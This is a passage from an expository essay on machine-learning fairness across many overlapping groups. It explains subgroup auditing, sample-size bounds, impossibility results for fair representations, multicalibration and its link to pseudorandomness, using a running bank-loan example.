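This equivalence implies that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can carry out the search quickly on every possible dataset, even if the groups are only combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Real datasets are usually easier than the worst case. Wherever an ordinary method such as regression finds a good predictor, it can also serve as an auditor.

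Kearns and colleagues also use the audit to train models, in a game between two algorithms, a Learner that picks models and an Auditor that picks groups. In each round, the Auditor looks for the group with the highest score, averaged over the Learner's models so far. The Learner then trains a new model, with a penalty for unfairness to the groups the Auditor has already found. The final classifier picks one of the Learner's models at random for each decision.

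They tried this on data about 1,994 American communities, using 122 features to predict which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. Eighteen features, mostly about race, defined the groups. Each group consisted of the communities for which some weighted sum of these features exceeded a threshold, so the list of groups was infinitely long. The fairness criterion was that the model should mistake low-crime communities for high-crime ones equally often in every group (an equal false positive rate). Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of 30%. The trained models ranged from about 21% error with no measured unfairness to about 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025. A group would have that score if, for example, its low-crime communities made up a quarter of the dataset and its false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 10 percentage points.

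A follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, covered four datasets, about crime, bar exams, school performance and income. Models trained to be fair on each attribute separately were often still unfair to combinations of attributes, so gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it. Removing most of this unfairness reduced accuracy only slightly. However, these results come from the training data, and one dataset had only 396 students and five protected attributes. Some of its subgroups must be very small, and a gap in a small subgroup may be due to chance.

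### How many people a long list needs

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, because a combination can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. To check whether a larger population is fair to all of them, a bank has to estimate a rate for each one from a sample.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be off. If the sample contains m people from a group, the probability that their rate differs from the group's true rate by t or more is at most

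2 · exp(−2t²m)

With K groups, the probability that at least one estimate is that far off is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives

m = ln(40K) / (2t²)

For a single group and a margin of 5 percentage points, m is 738. For all 59,049 groups, m is 2,935, so that many people in each group are enough for 95% confidence that every estimate is within 5 points. The inequality is conservative, and a more exact calculation would require somewhat fewer. By this standard, the thousand loans are too few to check even group A, which has 400 members.

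The number of groups has grown almost 60,000-fold, but the number of people needed in each has only quadrupled. Finding those people is harder, because the ten attributes divide the population into 1,024 cells. Even if all the cells were equally large, the bank would need about three million people to have 2,900 in each. In practice some cells would be far smaller than others, so the bank would need many more.

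Kearns and colleagues need less data because their measure gives small groups less weight. The sample they require grows in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. But this weighting also removes most of the protection for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has a rate 40 percentage points below the overall rate would score only 0.004. Ferrara's tests instead flag such groups as too small to judge.

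### When the population changes

Even with enough people, a successful check applies only to the population that the bank sampled. Some researchers have hoped to avoid this limit by converting data once into a *fair representation*, so that every model anyone later trains on it will be fair. But Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee Independence in every population.

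The proof starts with any two groups and any model that does not make the same prediction for everyone. Some kind of person in the first group must get a different prediction from some kind of person in the second. If the model's predictions are constant in one group, someone in the other group gets a different one, and if they vary in both, each group contains people the model accepts and people it rejects. In a population where everyone in the first group is of the first kind and everyone in the second group is of the second kind, the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Any useful representation allows some model whose predictions vary, so no useful representation can rule out this outcome.

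In the loan example, the model that predicts repayment for young members of A and old members of B accepts half of each group. If the bank opens a branch near a university and only young people apply, the same model accepts every applicant from A and none from B. If 70% of the applicants in each group are young, it accepts 70% of A and 30% of B.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with training data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch where 80 people from the first group and 37 from the second apply. Independence compares rates within groups, so a change in group sizes alone would not violate it, but it fails when the kinds of people within each group change.

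Requiring equal rates in every possible population leads to constant predictions, much as requiring them in every group does, because each population is just another selection of people. Separation can conflict with accuracy even when the population stays the same. Suppose two banks want to predict different labels for the same people. No representation can guarantee Separation for both labels and also allow perfect predictions of both, unless the groups have equal base rates on each label.

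Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer can achieve equal rates for a known, fixed population. Their results also concern a guarantee that would hold whatever model a malicious user trained. A bank that checks its own model at each branch and recalculates its weights when the applicants change doesn't need such a guarantee.

### Calibration on many groups

Besides equal rates, one can require calibration for a list of groups. A score is *calibrated* if it equals the repayment rate of the people who receive it, as Hedden's version of Sufficiency requires. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) require calibration within every group on a list, where the groups may overlap, and call this *multicalibration*.

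They worry about a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. The score may be calibrated there, because it matches the community's average, but it harms the members who would have repaid. In the thousand loans, a score of 50% for everyone is calibrated in A, in B, among the young and among the old. If the bank adds the four cells to its list and has nothing else on file, calibration requires scores of 75%, 25%, 33% and 67%. As the list grows, equal rates and calibration pull in opposite directions:

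| List of groups | Equal rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, the young and the old | Scores may differ between cells if these four groups have the same average score | A score of 50% for everyone is still allowed |
| The four cells | Every cell must have the same average score | Each cell's score must match its own repayment rate |
| Every group | Everyone must have the same score | Everyone who repaid must have 100%, and everyone else 0% |

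The last entry follows from swapping Ana for Ben, as in the proof that perfectly fair data is constant. In any group where scores are calibrated, the average score equals the share who repaid, so score minus label averages zero. If this holds in every group of 400, replacing Ana with Ben leaves that average unchanged, so score minus label is the same for both of them. The same is true of any two applicants, so all thousand have the same difference. Since the differences average zero, every applicant's score equals their label.

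Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that protecting every subpopulation "would essentially require perfect predictions", which nobody can learn from a small sample. A model that met both standards for every group would have to give everyone the same score and predict every label correctly, which is possible only if everyone has the same label.

To keep the standard attainable, they limit the list to groups that a simple enough computation can pick out from the data on file, such as combinations of four attributes. Their reason resembles von Mises's reply to Kamke. Suppose that for ten days a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts violate Separation, and the mayor of the rainy city could complain that the forecaster gave its sunny days a higher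 chance of rain than sunny days in the other city. But nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

Their algorithm starts with any set of scores. It looks for a listed group and a score level at which the actual frequency differs from the score by more than a chosen tolerance, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more. For the thousand loans, starting from 50% for everyone, four corrections are enough, one for each cell. The average squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.21. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But by their bound, halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as many records, and halving the size of the smallest group requires almost three times as many.

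Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, at least in principle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can always find a multicalibrated model whose average squared error is less than 6α above that of the best model in any chosen comparison set, where α is the tolerance. This bound is loose. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it allows an increase of 0.06, more than the whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.21 in the loan example. But the allowed increase approaches zero as the tolerance does, whereas the loss that Independence causes when true rates differ remains however precisely the bank estimates those rates.

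Neither standard is right for every case. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equalising the predicted rates would hide a real risk. Multicalibration would make the company selling the test look for differences both among Ashkenazi Jews and among everyone else. Poor calibration can also do harm. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites research on a system for managing the care of high-risk patients, in which calibration differed by race. Because such systems offer help to patients whose scores exceed a threshold, the errors can lead to unequal access to care.

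But calibrated scores are only as good as the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say unfair data is the most important problem multicalibration does not address.

### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

Multicalibration also leads back to the comparison between fairness and randomness. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) ask whether anyone could tell the outcomes that a model expects from the real ones. For each applicant, toss a coin whose chance of landing heads is the applicant's score, and write down the result as a simulated label. Then compare two lists of pairs:

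(group membership, simulated label) and (group membership, real label)

The scores are *multiaccurate* if the two lists have almost the same distribution for every group under consideration. They are *multicalibrated* if this is still true after adding each person's score to both lists. Computer scientists define pseudorandomness similarly, calling a sequence pseudorandom if no test from a given collection can distinguish it from real coin tosses.

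The second condition is stricter. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of repaying, and a model gives half of the people a score of 0% and the other half a score of 100%. Half of the simulated labels are then 1s, as in reality, so the model is multiaccurate for the population as a whole. But anyone who can see the scores can tell that they are wrong, because about half of the people with a score of 0% repay.

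Derr and Williamson's condition is a special case of multiaccuracy. If every score equals the base rate, all the simulated labels are flips of the same coin, and the scores are multiaccurate exactly when the real labels have (almost) the base rate in every listed group. Dwork and colleagues allow a different coin for each person, so labels can look random to someone who knows the scores, even though the features predict them well. Data that are random in this sense can still be useful, because the randomness is only in what the scores leave unexplained.

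The link lets researchers apply results from other fields. Cryptographers study when someone can fake a few bits of information about a secret without anyone noticing. Dwork and colleagues use a known limit on such fakes to prove that multiaccurate models cannot, in general, be simpler than the rules that pick out the groups. No small model can pass every efficient test, so a more intricate list of groups can require a more complex model. They also find a close match between a strict form of multicalibration and Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem that any large, dense network can be divided into parts whose connections look random. For labels with more than two possible values, their methods need less data, because the term for the number of groups now adds to the requirement instead of multiplying it.

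### Fairness without a list

All these methods need a list of groups, or at least a rule that generates one. Räz describes an ideal that needs neither, which he calls *Leibniz fairness* after the philosopher who held that we live in the best of all possible worlds. People with unlimited resources would consider every member of a finite population and decide which prediction would be fair for each, or how likely each possible prediction should be. They could take merit, group membership, moral principles and anything else into account. Any remaining difference between groups would then be deliberate, and nobody could gerrymander the result because nothing would be left to adjust. Räz compares this ideal to a one-time pad, an encryption method that is unbreakable but rarely practical.

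Unlike fairness to every group, Leibniz fairness lets predictions differ between people, but it gives no guidance about the next applicant. Räz explains that adding one person means reassessing the whole population, since that person may change how the others should be treated. A bank that had decided a thousand cases would have to reconsider all of them when the next application arrived.

Räz therefore offers Leibniz fairness as an ideal that practical measures can approximate, not as a test a bank could run. Any approximation that covers new applicants has to treat some people alike because of features they share, and someone has to decide which shared features count.
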